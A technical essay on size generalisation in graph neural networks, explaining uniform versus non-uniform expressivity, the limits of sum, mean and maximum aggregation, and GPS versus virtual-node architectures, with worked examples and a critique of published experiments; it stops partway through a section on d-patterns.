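# Do neural networks that can express a function at every input size learn to generalise to larger inputs?

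## What it means to express a function at every size, and what it means to learn it

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. Molecules, road maps and social networks can all be represented as graphs. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and returns a number or a label, either for each node or for the whole graph. People use these networks in drug design, weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation (the search for a best route, schedule or assignment). The network applies the same weights (the numbers adjusted during training) at every node, so one trained network accepts graphs of any size. An engineer can therefore train it on graphs of thirty nodes and run it on graphs of thirty thousand.

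*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) points out that labelling a large graph with the correct answer may mean solving a large and hard optimisation problem. Small graphs are easy to label, so it would be useful to train a network on them and apply it to large ones. The open question is whether its answers would still be right. Transformers, the networks behind language models, raise a closely related question, since they accept sequences of any length much as graph networks accept graphs of any size.

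### Message passing on a small graph

The standard design is the message-passing network, or MPNN. Each node $v$ carries a vector of numbers $h_v$, which starts out as the node's input features. In every layer each node collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them, and updates its own. Slightly simplified from Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, layer $t$ computes

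$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}^{(t)}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big)\Big),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and the double braces mark a multiset, a collection in which repeats count and order does not. AGG is the aggregation, usually a sum, mean, maximum or minimum. UPD is usually a small feedforward network (also called an MLP), which alternates multiplication by weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function. If the task needs one answer for the whole graph, a readout combines all the final node vectors in the same order-independent way.

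A graph has four nodes, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The first three form a triangle, and $d$ is connected only to $c$. The nodes have no features, so each starts with the number 1. The update discards each node's own value and keeps the aggregate of its neighbours' values. With sum aggregation, every node then holds its degree, the number of its neighbours. A sum readout gives 8, which is twice the number of edges because every edge has two ends, so halving it gives the correct count, 4. The same weights count the edges of any graph. With mean or maximum aggregation, every node still holds 1 after the layer, as it would in any graph where each node has a neighbour, so the degrees are lost.

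| Value at each node | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer, sum aggregation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| After one layer, mean or maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum aggregation, then a virtual node that sums | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Softmax attention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show ways round a weakness of message passing, which is that information travels only one edge per layer. A virtual node is an extra global step: it aggregates the vectors of all nodes and adds the result (here 8) to each of them. A graph transformer instead uses softmax attention between all pairs of nodes. Node $v$ receives the weighted average $\sum_u \alpha_{vu} W_V h_u$ over every node $u$ in the graph, with

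$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp\big(q_v \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_h}\big)}{\sum_{w}\exp\big(q_v \cdot k_w/\sqrt{d_h}\big)}, \qquad q_v = W_Q h_v,\quad k_u = W_K h_u,$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained matrices and $d_h$ is the length of the vectors $q$ and $k$. The weights $\alpha_{vu}$ are positive and add up to one. On the example graph all four nodes are alike, each gets weight 1/4, and with $W_V = 1$ the average is 1. On four thousand identical nodes it would be 1 again. Attention of this kind makes no use of the edges, so the common variant GPS runs message passing along the edges in parallel with it.

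What can message passing not do at all? The usual yardstick is the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL, an old procedure for checking whether two graphs differ. It gives every node a colour and then repeatedly applies the rule

$$C^{l}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(C^{l-1}(v),\ \{\!\{C^{l-1}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big),$$

where HASH assigns a fresh colour to each new combination. This is message passing with an update that never loses information. On the example graph, one round gives $a$ and $b$ a shared colour and gives $c$ and $d$ a colour each, and later rounds split nothing further. Now compare two separate triangles with a single ring of six nodes. Every node in either graph has two neighbours of the same colour, so the colours never diverge and the test cannot tell the graphs apart. No message-passing network can either, unless something extra marks the nodes: two groups proved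 in 2019 that such networks separate exactly the nodes that 1-WL separates. Luo and Virtema (2026), in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, add a qualification that matters a good deal for larger graphs. The match with 1-WL concerns what some network or other of the architecture can distinguish, and it leaves open which functions a single network can compute on all inputs.

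### One network for every size, or one network per size

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions that an architecture can compute, over all choices of weights and layer widths. Let $h$ be a target function on graphs, and write $|G|$ for the number of nodes of a graph $G$. Saying that the architecture can express $h$ can mean two things.

$$\text{Non-uniform:}\quad \forall \varepsilon>0\ \ \forall n\ \ \exists f_n \in \mathcal F\ \ \forall G \text{ with } |G|=n:\quad |f_n(G)-h(G)| \le \varepsilon$$

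$$\text{Uniform:}\quad \forall \varepsilon>0\ \ \exists f \in \mathcal F\ \ \forall n\ \ \forall G \text{ with } |G|=n:\quad |f(G)-h(G)| \le \varepsilon$$

The two versions differ only in where "for every $n$" appears. In the non-uniform version it comes before the choice of network, so graphs of ten nodes and graphs of eleven may have unrelated networks. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe note in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* that the network may even grow exponentially with $n$. In the uniform version a single network must work for every size, though it may still depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. The edge counter above is uniform and exact.

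Most of the theory of graph networks is non-uniform, though papers often don't say so. According to Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe, this habit led to the common belief that sum aggregation can do whatever mean and maximum aggregation can. The theorem behind that belief is a non-uniform result about telling graphs apart over a finite set of inputs. In the uniform setting, being better at telling graphs apart does not imply being better at approximating functions on them.

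The choice of definition can reverse which of two aggregation methods is more expressive. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) studies networks that answer yes or no at each node. Mean aggregation is strictly more expressive than maximum and strictly less expressive than sum in the non-uniform setting, but less expressive than both in the uniform setting. The uniform result covers properties definable in monadic second-order logic, a standard logic, and assumes continuous update functions and a threshold on the final output, which most networks in use have.

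### Why universality at a fixed size is cheap

Architectures often come with a proof of universality, meaning that they can approximate any function. At a fixed input size this is a weak property, because a lookup table can also represent any function. Four labelled nodes have six possible edges, so there are $2^6 = 64$ graphs on them. For any target function, such as whether three colours suffice to colour the nodes so that no edge joins two of the same colour, a table can list the right answer for each of the 64 graphs. A network that reproduces this table computes the target on all four-node graphs without needing a general method for colouring graphs. The table has no row for a five-node graph, and a table for ten-node graphs would need $2^{45}$ rows, about 35 trillion.

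To turn the table into a network, someone has to feed the graph in as numbers. Positional encodings do this. They are node features that a program computes from the graph's structure before training, and graph transformers generally rely on them. A common one starts from the graph's Laplacian, the matrix with the node degrees on the diagonal, $-1$ wherever an edge joins two nodes, and 0 elsewhere. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are its eigenvalues and $u_1,\dots,u_n$ matching orthonormal eigenvectors, node $v$ receives the list

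$$\pi(G,v) = (\lambda_1, u_{1v}, \lambda_2, u_{2v}, \dots, \lambda_n, u_{nv}).$$

The Laplacian equals $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i u_i^{\top}$, so the lists of eigenvalues and eigenvectors together determine the whole graph. Both lists are needed. For example, two nodes joined by an edge can have the same eigenvectors as two nodes without one, and only the eigenvalues differ (0 and 2 with the edge, 0 and 0 without it).

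From here, Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues (2024) prove in a few lines, in *Distinguished In Uniform*, that a two-layer feedforward network is universal at size $n$. They stack the encodings of the $n$ nodes into one long vector for every $n$-node graph and every order of its nodes, which gives a finite set of points. Graphs that differ by more than the order of their nodes never share a point, so no point needs two different values, and some continuous function takes the right value at each one. The classical universal approximation theorem then gives a two-layer network within $\varepsilon$ of that function on the whole set. A similar argument works for a one-layer message-passing network. The encodings and the fixed size therefore explain why graph transformers with these encodings are universal, a result from earlier work that had made attention look far more powerful than message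 passing.

All of this is consistent with the 1-WL limit. The Laplacian of two triangles has eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 and that of the six-ring has 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, so the encodings distinguish the two graphs before the network processes them.

The argument fails once $n$ can grow, because the set of inputs becomes infinite and no finite network can memorise it. The feedforward network also has a fixed input length, so it cannot take larger graphs at all. In practice, programs also keep only the first few eigenvectors, which are not enough to determine a graph of unlimited size. Random node features, another popular way to mark nodes, have the same problem. They make message passing universal at any fixed size, but Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, observe that the constructions need ever more numerical precision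 as graphs grow.

### Size generalisation and the limits of statistical guarantees

A network can express a function at every size if some choice of weights computes it at every size, but size generalisation depends on the weights that training finds. Yehudai and colleagues define the problem using two probability distributions over graphs, $P_1$ for small graphs and $P_2$ for large ones, and a task that some graph network solves at all sizes. Training uses labelled samples from $P_1$, and the goal is low error on $P_2$. *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes size generalisation from two related ideas. Size transferability compares the outputs of one fixed model on graphs of different sizes, whether or not those outputs are correct. Statistical generalisation compares the error on a training sample with the error on the population the sample came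 from.

Learning theory has plenty to offer on statistical generalisation. A typical result, which Vasileiou and colleagues adapt to message-passing networks, concerns yes-or-no tasks and uses the VC dimension $D$ of a class of networks, the largest number of graphs to which the class can assign labels in every possible combination. If the $N$ training graphs are independent draws from a distribution $P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network $f$ in the class satisfies

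$$R(f) - \hat R(f)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2D}{N}\Big(1+\log\frac{N}{D}\Big)}\ +\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $\hat R(f)$ is the average error on the training graphs and $R(f)$ the expected error on a new draw from $P$. With enough data the two nearly agree.

However, both errors are measured on graphs from the same $P$. Suppose $P$ only produces graphs of up to 50 nodes, and two networks agree on all of those graphs but disagree on every larger one. Their expected errors are identical, and more samples from $P$ cannot distinguish them. The bound still holds, but it doesn't apply to graphs with more than 50 nodes. Vasileiou and colleagues note that once training and test distributions differ, the usual proof tools no longer apply, and even the definition of a generalisation gap becomes unclear. Widening $P$ to include larger graphs has a drawback, because the VC dimension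 can rise with graph size. For sufficiently wide networks of $L$ layers, on graphs of at most $n$ nodes with yes-or-no features, the VC dimension equals the largest number of such graphs that 1-WL can tell apart in $L$ rounds.

### Four conditions for working on larger inputs

For a trained network to work on larger inputs, weights that compute the function at every size must exist, the training data must rule out weights that fail at larger sizes, the optimiser must find weights that work, and the effect of small errors in the weights must not grow with the size of the input.

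The edge counter is simple enough to check against all four. Suppose the layer computes $w$ times the sum of the neighbours' values plus a constant $c$, and the readout sums over nodes. On a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, the output is $2wm + cn$, which equals $m$ for every graph when $w = 1/2$ and $c = 0$. If the architecture had no such weights, no training data or method could make it count edges correctly at every size, which is why Nerem and colleagues call representation across sizes a prerequisite for size generalisation.

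Suppose every training graph is a ring. A ring has as many edges as nodes, so any weights with $2w + c = 1$ fit perfectly, including $w = 0$, $c = 1$, which counts nodes. If the training set also includes a path of three nodes, only one choice of weights fits.

Gradient-based training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training error, then finds the right pair, because every local minimum of this tiny model's squared error is also a global minimum. Deeper networks offer no such assurance, and Rosenbluth and colleagues state in *Distinguished In Uniform* that an architecture's ability to express a function does not guarantee that training will find it. The choice of optimiser also matters when more than one pair fits the data. On rings alone, gradient descent from $w = c = 0$ settles at $w = 0.4$, $c = 0.2$, which is wrong for every graph with more edges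 than nodes. A training method that favoured $c = 0$ would have found the right pair from the same data, so the conditions on data and on optimiser can partly substitute for each other.

Errors that grow with size are easy to overlook because they are invisible on the training graphs. If training stops at $w = 0.505$, the count is off by one on a graph of 100 edges and by 100 on a graph of 10,000. The relative error stays at one per cent, but the uniform definition above sets a fixed $\varepsilon$ for all sizes, so any $w$ other than exactly 1/2 violates it on large enough graphs. The relative error also grows if larger graphs need more rounds of the same step. An overshoot of one per cent per round multiplies the result by about 2.7 after a hundred rounds.

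Some architectures limit how much the effect of feature errors can grow with graph size. Nerem and colleagues prove that networks of fixed depth with mean, maximum or minimum aggregation and a mean readout have a Lipschitz constant (a bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes) that does not depend on graph size. If no node's initial features move by more than $\delta$, the output moves by at most $L\delta$, with the same $L$ for all graphs. This bound applies to errors in the features, with the weights held fixed. When the input features stay within fixed limits, so does the output, so these networks cannot express an edge count, which has no upper limit, at every graph size.

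Researchers disagree about which of these conditions is decisive. The two papers by Rosenbluth and co-authors emphasise whether suitable weights exist. On this view, an architecture that cannot express the target uniformly will fail on larger graphs, while one that can has at least a chance of learning the right weights, as sometimes happens in their experiments. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. Even where good weights exist, other weights may fit small graphs equally well but fail on large ones, and in their experiments training tends to find those weights instead. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, they prove that a suitably chosen finite training set, together with a regularisation term (a penalty added to the training error) that limits the network's Lipschitz constant, guarantees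 a small error on graphs of every size. Their theorem addresses the data and the growth of errors, but it assumes that the architecture can approximate the target at all sizes under the same limit, and that the optimiser brings the penalised training error close to zero.

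## The view that uniform expressivity decides what generalises

If no network with a given architecture stays close to the target function at every input size, training cannot produce one. This is the main reason to care about uniform expressivity.

Rosenbluth (2025) states this view most firmly in *On The Uniform Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, arguing that non-uniform networks "fail miserably" on graphs larger than the training graphs, both in theory and in the experiments.

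The failure may occur only at enormous sizes, though. An architecture that missed the target slightly, and only on graphs of a billion nodes, would still not express it uniformly. Most of the theorems below show something stronger, that the error grows without limit as the graphs grow, but they don't give a size by which a trained network must have failed.

The positive half of the argument is more modest. In *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* (2023), Rosenbluth and colleagues treat it as an experimental question. They ask whether the existence of a network that works at every input size makes it more likely that training on a small part of the size range will produce such a network.

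### Counting, averaging and taking the maximum

In a star graph, one centre has $k$ neighbours (the leaves), and the leaves have no other edges. Every node starts with the value 1, and the target at the centre is $k$. Sum aggregation computes this in one layer. Mean and maximum aggregation lose the degrees, as they did on the four-node graph, and further layers don't help because all nodes keep equal values. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) makes the same point about mean and maximum aggregation for any graph whose nodes all have the same feature.

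A mean or maximum network therefore gives the same output for a star with 10 leaves as for one with 10,000, so its error on one of the two counts must be at least 4,995. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove the general statement by showing that the centre's output stays below a limit that depends on the network's layers but not on $k$, while the target grows without bound.

Mean and maximum cannot replace each other either. Suppose the centre has $k$ neighbours with the value 0 and one more with the value $b$, which is 0 or 1. The maximum is $b$ and the mean is $b/(k+1)$. When $b=1$, a maximum network gives the same output for $k=1$ and $k=100$, but the mean drops from 0.5 to about 0.01, so the network's error is more than 0.24 for at least one of them. For a mean network, take $k=999$. Changing $b$ from 0 to 1 then changes the mean by only 0.001. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most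 10, its two outputs differ by at most 0.01, while the maximum changes from 0 to 1. With a larger Lipschitz constant, the same failure occurs at a larger $k$.

For yes-or-no properties of a node, Schönherr and Lutz match each type of aggregation to a logic in the non-uniform setting, where each graph size can have its own network. Networks with maximum aggregation can express statements such as "some neighbour has property P", those with mean aggregation "at least a third of the neighbours have P", and those with sum aggregation "at least three neighbours have P". For mean aggregation, the match no longer holds when a single network must work for every graph size.

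Sum aggregation can fail when features can take arbitrarily large values. In another star, the centre starts with 0, each of the $k$ leaves starts with the same positive whole number $c$, and the target at the centre is $c$. The mean and maximum of the leaves are both $c$, so either aggregation solves the task in one layer. The sum is $kc$, so a sum network would have to divide by $k$ to recover $c$. It can compute $k$, but its feedforward networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$, which makes them piecewise linear, so they can approximate division only over a limited range.

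Rosenbluth and colleagues turn this into a proof with polynomials. Let $u$ be the value at the centre and $v$ the value at each leaf. Writing $F$ for the update network, each layer computes

$$u \leftarrow F(u,\ kv), \qquad v \leftarrow F(v,\ u).$$

A ReLU network applies one of finitely many linear formulas (with a constant added), depending on where its input falls. After any fixed number of layers, the centre's value is therefore one of a finite list of polynomials in $k$ and $c$. The value $c$ starts at the leaves and is multiplied by $k$ whenever it passes to the centre, so every term in the centre's polynomials that contains $c$ also contains $k$. For example, the centre's polynomial can be $3+2kc$ but not $3+c$.

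To stay within $\varepsilon$ of a fixed $c$ as $k$ grows, the output must remain bounded. So for large $k$, only polynomials that do not change with $k$ can apply, and each of these equals its constant term. The list of polynomials is finite, so one of these constants is the largest. If $c$ exceeds that constant by more than $\varepsilon$, the network misses the target for large enough $k$.

The proof relies on $c$ having no upper limit. If all features lie between 0 and 1, sum networks can approximate every mean network and every maximum network at all sizes. The construction for the mean compares it with a series of thresholds. The mean of $n$ neighbours exceeds a threshold $s$ exactly when their sum minus $sn$ exceeds zero, and sum aggregation can compute both the sum and $n$. Thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 locate the mean to within about 0.1, and halving the error takes twice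 as many thresholds.

For the maximum, the network splits each neighbour's value into a row of units. In units of 0.25, the value 0.6 becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.1, 0) and 0.3 becomes (0.25, 0.05, 0, 0). The network adds the rows to get (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0), caps each entry at 0.25, and sums the entries to get 0.6. In general, the result overshoots the maximum by at most one unit. The size of these imitations grows exponentially with the number of layers they imitate, and the paper leaves open whether a smaller construction exists.

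Sum networks can also fail when features are bounded. Suppose a centre is connected to $k$ middle nodes, each middle node is connected to the same $c$ leaves, every node has the value 1, and the target output at the centre is $c$. A network with both sum and mean aggregation can count the leaves at each middle node and average those counts at the centre. No network with sum aggregation alone can approximate $c$ across all graph sizes, because the count again reaches the centre multiplied by $k$.

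Rosenbluth adds a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a node's own feature exceeds the mean of its neighbours' features, which shows that large outputs do not explain why sum networks fail. In the example, $k$ nodes with feature $d$ are each connected to all of $k$ nodes with feature $c$. Every layer that carries a value across the edges multiplies it by $k$. At the nodes that started with $d$, $d$ therefore appears only with even powers of $k$, and $c$ only with odd powers. For large $k$, the highest power dominates the output and involves only one of the two features, so a sum network cannot determine which is larger, while a mean network can.

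What a network can express at every size also depends on its messages. In all these networks the messages are one-sided, meaning that each node sends its neighbours only its own vector. If the message can depend on the vectors at both ends of the edge, a sum network can decide whether a node has a neighbour of higher degree than itself. Rosenbluth proves that no sum network with one-sided messages can do this at every size, although the two designs are equally expressive at any fixed size.

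Combining all three aggregations is not enough either. On star graphs whose nodes all have the same feature, the output of any such network is a single polynomial in $k$ once $k is large enough. The network therefore cannot approximate a target such as $\sqrt{k}$, which no polynomial approaches. The remedy proposed in the thesis is recurrence. A sum network that can repeat the same layer as many times as the graph requires can compute every message-passing algorithm, with only a polynomial overhead in time and memory.

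### Softmax attention against a virtual node

In *Distinguished In Uniform* (2024), Rosenbluth and colleagues compare a virtual node with the softmax attention of GPS, two additions to message passing that give each node access to the whole graph.

Neither architecture is universal across sizes. A single network of either kind runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph. If it could decide at every size whether a graph is 3-colourable, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. Adding positional encodings computable in polynomial time doesn't change this.

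A simple function, the square of the number of nodes, $|V|^2$, is the first target used to separate the two architectures. Suppose a graph has $n$ nodes and no edges, and all its features lie within fixed limits. Softmax attention returns a weighted average, so none of its outputs can exceed the largest value it averages. Message passing adds nothing that grows with $n$, because no node has a neighbour. The feedforward networks have finite Lipschitz constants, so they map bounded inputs to bounded outputs. After every layer, each node's vector therefore stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $n$.

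Only the readout can then grow with the graph. If it sums over the nodes, the output of GPS is at most $Cn$ for some constant $C$. However large $C$ is, the gap $n^2-Cn$ eventually exceeds any fixed error bound as $n$ grows. GPS does even worse with a mean readout, because its output doesn't grow at all.

A virtual node removes the obstacle by summing a 1 from every node and giving every node the total, $n$. The final readout then adds up $n$ copies of $n$ and returns $n^2$.

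The converse needs a target that attention can compute and a virtual node cannot. The authors build one from an attention head whose weights they choose by hand. Their graph $G_{l,r}$ has no edges. It contains $l$ nodes of type 1, with features $(2,1)$, and $l\cdot r$ nodes of type 2, with features $(2,2)$. The query is the sum of a node's two features, so it is 3 for type 1 and 4 for type 2. The keys are 7 and 10, and the values to be averaged are 3 and 2. A node of type 1 then gives a score of $3\cdot 7=21$ to each node of its own type and $3\cdot 10=30$ to each node of type 2, and its attention output is

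$$\frac{3e^{21}+2r\,e^{30}}{e^{21}+r\,e^{30}}=\frac{3+2re^{9}}{1+re^{9}} .$$

For a node of type 2 the scores are 28 and 40, which puts $e^{12}$ in place of $e^9$. A sum readout over all nodes gives the target,

$$h(G_{l,r}) = l\left(\frac{3+2re^{9}}{1+re^{9}} + r\,\frac{3+2re^{12}}{1+re^{12}}\right),$$

so a GPS network with this head and this readout computes $h$ exactly.

A virtual node has access only to totals and averages over all nodes. Summing over the graph multiplies by $l$ and $r$, and averaging divides by $1+r$. Because the feedforward parts are piecewise linear, every output of such a network equals one of finitely many combinations of terms of the form

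$$l^i\, r^j\, \frac{r^y}{(1+r)^x}.$$

The target has the denominators $1+re^9$ and $1+re^{12}$, which no such combination reproduces. For fixed $r$ the target grows in proportion to $l$, so a network that stays close to it must grow at the same rate. Two different rational functions of $r$ agree at only finitely many points, so the rates differ for every large enough $r$. The error then goes to infinity as $l$ grows, so no virtual-node network approximates $h$ at all sizes.

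### What training found

Rosenbluth and colleagues tested their 2023 theorems on the star with leaf value $c$ and on the three-level graph with $c$ leaves, where the right answer is $c$ in both cases. They trained two-layer networks on all 10,000 combinations of $k$ and $c$ from 1 to 100, then tested them with both numbers between 101 and 1,000. On the star, only $k$ changes the size of the graph, while larger values of $c$ extend the range of the features. On the three-level graph, both numbers change the size. They report the relative error, which is the absolute error divided by $c$, so a network that always answered 0 would score 1.

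Mean networks learned the star task almost perfectly, with a relative error below $10^{-4}$ for every combination of $k$ and $c$, and below $10^{-6}$ when $c$ lay in the training range. The number of leaves made almost no difference. Sum networks had a relative error of about 1 at $k=500$ even when $c$ was at most 100, and their error rose with both $k$ and $c$. Maximum aggregation needed no separate test because it returns the same values as the mean on these graphs.

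The three-level graph is the more instructive example, because a network with sum and mean aggregation can compute the answer exactly at every size. This network did much better than one with sum aggregation alone, but its relative error was still around 0.1 at $k=500$ and slightly more at $k=1{,}000$. The exact solution requires the first layer to use only the sums and the second only the means. Rosenbluth concedes that stochastic gradient descent did not learn this function in fine detail.

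In the 2024 comparison, Rosenbluth and colleagues trained GPS and virtual-node networks with three layers and a width of 256. Both used GCN layers, a common variant of mean aggregation, for message passing, and GPS also received Laplacian positional encodings. For the target $|V|^2$, the training set had 100,000 random graphs with 10 to 50 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 200. The virtual-node network predicted the square accurately over the whole test range. GPS did well up to 50 nodes, but its relative error rose quickly on larger graphs.

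For $h$ the training set again held 100,000 graphs, with $l$ between 1 and 10 and $r$ between 1 and 5, and in testing both went up to 50. The mean absolute error of both networks grew roughly in proportion to $l$ and to $r$, about twice as fast for the virtual-node network. The theorems concern graphs without edges, but the graphs in both experiments had random edges, with a mean degree between 1 and 5, so that the networks would have to learn to ignore them.

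They conclude that the theory extends to practice, most clearly for $|V|^2$. For $h$, GPS has the smaller error, which they interpret as consistent with the theorem that only GPS can express the target.

### Could the losing networks have passed the tests?

The result for $h$ does not support that reading. A GPS network can compute $h$ exactly, but the trained one still had an error that grew with graph size, so training had not found the exact solution. The virtual-node network's error also needs another explanation, because the part of $h$ that it cannot express is tiny at the sizes tested.

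To see this, note that $(3+2x)/(1+x)=2+1/(1+x)$. Applying this to both fractions in $h$, and using $|V|=l+lr$, gives

$$h(G_{l,r}) = 2|V| + \frac{l}{1+re^{9}} + \frac{lr}{1+re^{12}} .$$

Since $e^9$ is about 8,103 and $e^{12}$ about 162,755, the last two terms almost vanish.

| $l$ | $r$ | $\lvert V\rvert$ | $2\lvert V\rvert$ | Last two terms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.0013 |
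| 10 | 5 | 60 | 120 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.0065 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,550 | 5,100 | 0.0004 |

They never exceed 0.0065 in the test range, so the target there is practically twice the number of nodes. With a sum readout, any of these architectures can compute $2|V|$ by giving every node the value 2. This formula is off by 1 only on graphs with more than about 15,000 nodes, six times as many as the largest test graph. The theorem about virtual nodes is correct, but it matters only for graphs larger than those in the experiment.

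The plotted errors, by contrast, run on a scale up to 0.4, far above 0.0065. They have the shape that a slightly wrong weight would produce. A network that computes $(2+\delta)|V|$ has an error of $\delta\, l(1+r)$, which grows with both $l$ and $r$. If the plot uses the units of $h$, a $\delta$ of only 0.00016 gives an error of 0.4 on the largest test graph. The virtual-node network's $\delta$ would then be about twice that of GPS, which is a difference in how precisely training fitted one number. This difference could be chance, since the paper averages its benchmark results over several random seeds but mentions no repeated runs for the synthetic tests.

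This account assumes a sum readout, but the paper doesn't state which readout the synthetic experiments used. The exact GPS network for $h$ needs a sum readout. The small errors also suggest that the experiments used one, again assuming the errors are in the units of $h$. With a mean readout, bounded features and low degrees, the output of GPS would be bounded, so it could hardly match a target that rises from at most 120 in training to 5,100 in testing.

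The effect of normalisation is also uncertain. The theorems omit the layers that rescale node vectors between steps, which most transformers include. The authors argue that this makes no difference for GPS, because batch normalisation adds no expressive power (once trained, it multiplies and shifts by fixed amounts) and layer normalisation would not help with these targets. It could matter for the virtual node, since the paper's diagram of that architecture has a normalisation step after the virtual node. Layer normalisation there would force every node's vector into a fixed range and erase the stored count $n$, so the network's output could grow only linearly, as with GPS. The trained network followed $|V|^2$ well beyond its training sizes, so it probably used batch normalisation or none.

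The $|V|^2$ experiment is better evidence for the expressivity view, but it doesn't show that GPS had to fail at 200 nodes. With a sum readout, GPS can count the nodes and pass $n$ to a final feedforward network. That network cannot square every number, but with about 190 ReLU units it can form a piecewise linear function that equals $n^2$ at every whole number from 10 to 200. If the final network was as wide as the rest of the model, at 256 units, GPS could express $n^2$ over the entire test range.

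Training on graphs of at most 50 nodes gives no information about where the network's output should bend beyond 50. If the network continues in a straight line with the slope of $n^2$ at $n=50$, it returns 17,500 for 200 nodes. The correct answer is 40,000, so the relative error is 56 per cent.

A similar objection applies to the failure of sum networks on the star. Test features were bounded by 1,000, and by the 2023 paper's own theorem a wide enough sum network can approximate the mean over all of them. Rosenbluth sees some sign of this in the results, because the sum network's error changed relatively little with $k$ as long as $c$ stayed within its training range. But that error was near 1, so it is weak evidence that the network was approximating the mean.

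A weaker form of the expressivity view survives these objections. When an architecture cannot express a target uniformly, any network that fits the small graphs has features specific to their sizes, such as a bend at $n=50$ or a threshold at $c=100$. Larger graphs need further bends and thresholds, which the small graphs cannot determine. A virtual-node network can represent $|V|^2$ with a few weights that work at every size, so the small graphs can determine those weights. On this reading, uniform expressivity predicts which network generalises because it affects whether the training data can determine what larger graphs need.

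### Benchmarks and triangle counts

Tests on real data give no clear ranking. Rosenbluth and colleagues compared the architectures on six benchmarks, mostly molecules and images converted to graphs. GPS did better on one image task, with an F1 score of 0.388 against 0.324 for the best virtual-node network. The virtual-node network did better on the large molecular dataset, with an average precision of 0.314 against 0.291. The two were close on the other benchmarks. None of the networks were trained on small graphs and tested on larger ones, so these results have little bearing on size generalisation.

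Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *GraphUniverse*. Their software generates families of random graphs whose nodes belong to communities, with control over the number of nodes, the mean degree and how strongly nodes tend to connect within their own community. They trained nine architectures on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 nodes and of 550 to 700 nodes. The two tasks were to identify each node's community and to count the triangles in the whole graph.

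Accuracy in identifying communities fell by only about two per cent on larger graphs, where the surroundings that mostly reveal a node's community look much the same. Only three of the nine architectures learned to count triangles at the training sizes. These were GPS, Neural Sheaf Diffusion (a relative of message passing that learns a linear map for each edge) and GIN, a message-passing network with sum aggregation. On larger graphs, GPS kept its performance and GIN failed. Neural Sheaf Diffusion also kept its performance on the middle sizes, but ran out of memory on the largest. The authors suggest that GIN had overfitted to the sizes of its training graphs.

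This is the reverse of the $|V|^2$ experiment, where GPS fitted the small graphs and failed on the large ones. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorems, which limit GPS to linear growth, because triangle counts can grow more slowly than that. In the simplest random graphs with a fixed mean degree $d$, the expected number of triangles approaches $d^3/6$ as the number of nodes grows, although communities and a few nodes of very high degree raise it. Van Langendonck and colleagues also divide the error by the average number of nodes, so the same score means a larger absolute error on larger graphs.

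GIN's failure partly fits the expressivity view, because the 1-WL limit prevents message passing from counting triangles, even at a fixed size, when nodes have no features that tell them apart. But every node in these graphs has random features scattered around its community's average, and these can identify individual nodes. GIN may have used them in a way that worked only at the training sizes, or it may have relied on a property that correlated with triangles in small graphs, such as high degree. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In both, GIN fits the small graphs with a rule that is wrong for the large ones.

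## The view that small training graphs leave the solution undetermined

GIN fitted the triangle counts of small graphs but failed on larger ones, and several explanations remained possible. Yehudai and colleagues propose one that covers many such failures. The output of a message-passing network depends on the surroundings of each node, and large graphs often contain surroundings that never occur in small ones. The training labels don't constrain the output for those surroundings, so different sets of weights that fit every small graph can still give different outputs on large ones.

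### d-patterns

The $d$-pattern of a node is all the information about its surroundings that can reach it in $d$ layers of message passing. If $c_v$ is the initial feature of node $v$, the definition is

$$P_0(v)=c_v,\qquad P_d(v)=\big(P_{d-1}(v),\ \{\!\{P_{d-1}(u):u\in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

This is the 1-WL rule without the step that replaces each combination with a colour. When the nodes have no features, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern is its degree together with its neighbours' degrees.

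In the earlier graph, $a$, $b$ and $c$ form a triangle and a single edge joins $d$ to $c$. A larger graph adds a fifth node $e$, also joined only to $c$.

| Node | Degree before | Degree after | Neighbours' degrees before | Neighbours' degrees after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| $b$ | 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| $c$ | 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| $d$ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $e$ | – | 1 | – | 4 |

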